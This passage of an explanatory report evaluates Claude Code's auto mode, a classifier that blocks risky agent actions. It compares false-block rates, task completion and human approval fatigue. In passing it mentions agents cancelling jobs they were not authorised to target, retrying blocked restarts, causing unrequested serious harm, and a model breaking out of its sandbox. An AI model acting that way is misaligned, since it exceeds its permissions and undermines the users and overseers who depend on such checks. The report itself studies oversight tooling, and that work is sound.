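The choice of tasks explains much of the difference from Anthropic's figure. The employees' tool calls came from ordinary work, in which most commands are probably routine. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted only actions that change something. Auto mode also treats actions like restarting a service that customers depend on as risky, even when the user has asked for them.

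Both results can be true of the same classifier. Suppose 1% of the harmless actions at Anthropic were as ambiguous as those in the stress test, and auto mode blocked 19.8% of them and 0.2% of the rest. It would then block 0.4% of harmless actions overall, and half of those blocks would come from the ambiguous 1%. A programmer who manages live servers might see harmless actions blocked more often than one who mostly writes and tests code.

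Ji and colleagues counted an action as harmless if everything it affected matched the ticket, owner and system in the request. Anthropic's stricter standard requires the user to have authorised the particular target. One of its examples of a correct block is an agent that is told "cancel my job" and tries to cancel the job with the most similar name. In the stress test, a similar guess would count as harmless if it happened to be right. The classifier can't check the guess because it doesn't receive the list of jobs the agent looked up. Some of the 22 blocks may therefore be mistakes by the researchers' standard but correct by Anthropic's.

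Another language model, Claude Opus, applied the labels. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference. Repeated attempts affected the rate somewhat, because agents often retried blocked restarts one service at a time and each new block was counted separately. With only 22 blocks in total, a few such episodes can change the rate noticeably.

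### Effects on finished tasks

Ji and colleagues also ran the same model on the same requests with all permission checks turned off. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode (29.7%) and 42 with it (32.8%), so the performance gap is slightly negative. Auto mode helped most with service restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32, even though it also blocked the most harmless actions in this group. Blocking a forbidden restart can save a task, just as blocking a forbidden cancellation did for the airline agents. But with one attempt per task, the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

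*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 682 programming tasks in which the agent could easily cause harm, for example by leaking a password. The agent safely completed 44.0% of them with auto mode, compared with 57.4% with no approval step. Auto mode also blocked the command needed to finish the task in 3.9% of a separate set of 102 harmless tasks.

About three points of the 13-point loss may come from a change of program rather than from auto mode. The runs with auto mode took place inside Claude Code, while those without approval used a different program to run the agent. Wu and colleagues tested their own shield in both programs, and the agent completed 48.6% of the tasks in the other program and 45.5% in Claude Code. The agent and the classifier were also models from companies other than Anthropic, so the result shows how auto mode's design works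 with those models rather than how it performs for Anthropic's customers.

### What approval prompts cost

For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is approving actions one at a time. In a session with 200 actions that need approval, the user has to make 200 decisions. At Anthropic's measured rate, auto mode would mistakenly block 0.8 of those actions on average and ask the user about almost none.

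The August report suggests that people mostly don't use the prompts to catch dangerous commands, the benefit that might make them worth the trouble. By then, users were approving 97% of prompts. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a specially prepared environment. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

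| | Caught the dangerous command |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Auto mode, same commands | 89% |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. They had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, the fall in their catch rate over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

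The experiment doesn't measure how often the testers or auto mode would block harmless commands. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of prompts, which is more than auto mode's 0.4%. But some of those rejections stop harmful actions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many.

People also avoid prompts by giving the agent permission in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A shield that interrupts people too often may therefore protect them much less, because they turn it off. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off.

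Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so sessions with manual approval may have involved riskier work.

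### More finished work, but compared with what?

Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Anthropic attributes the increase to fewer interruptions. But programmers who already delegate a lot of work to the agent have the most to gain from auto mode and may be more likely to adopt it. Pull request counts also don't measure the size or quality of the changes. An experiment that randomly assigned programmers to one mode or the other would give a better estimate.

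The 25% figure is also not a performance gap as defined earlier, because the comparison group includes people who have to answer prompts, and auto mode removes interruptions for them. If someone previously worked with all checks off, auto mode can only add blocks and delays, though some of the blocks may prevent serious mistakes. The delays occur because a command can't run until the classifier has checked it.

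### Adaptation between models

Within a session, the agent can respond to a block by choosing a different action, but a lasting change in its behaviour requires a new model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is less prone to breaking out of its sandbox, so newer Claude models may be less inclined to overstep. If everyday coding shows a similar improvement, auto mode will have fewer dangerous actions to block. Unless the classifier also improves, it will block harmless actions no less often, and because of the base-rate effect these mistaken blocks will make up a larger share of all blocks.
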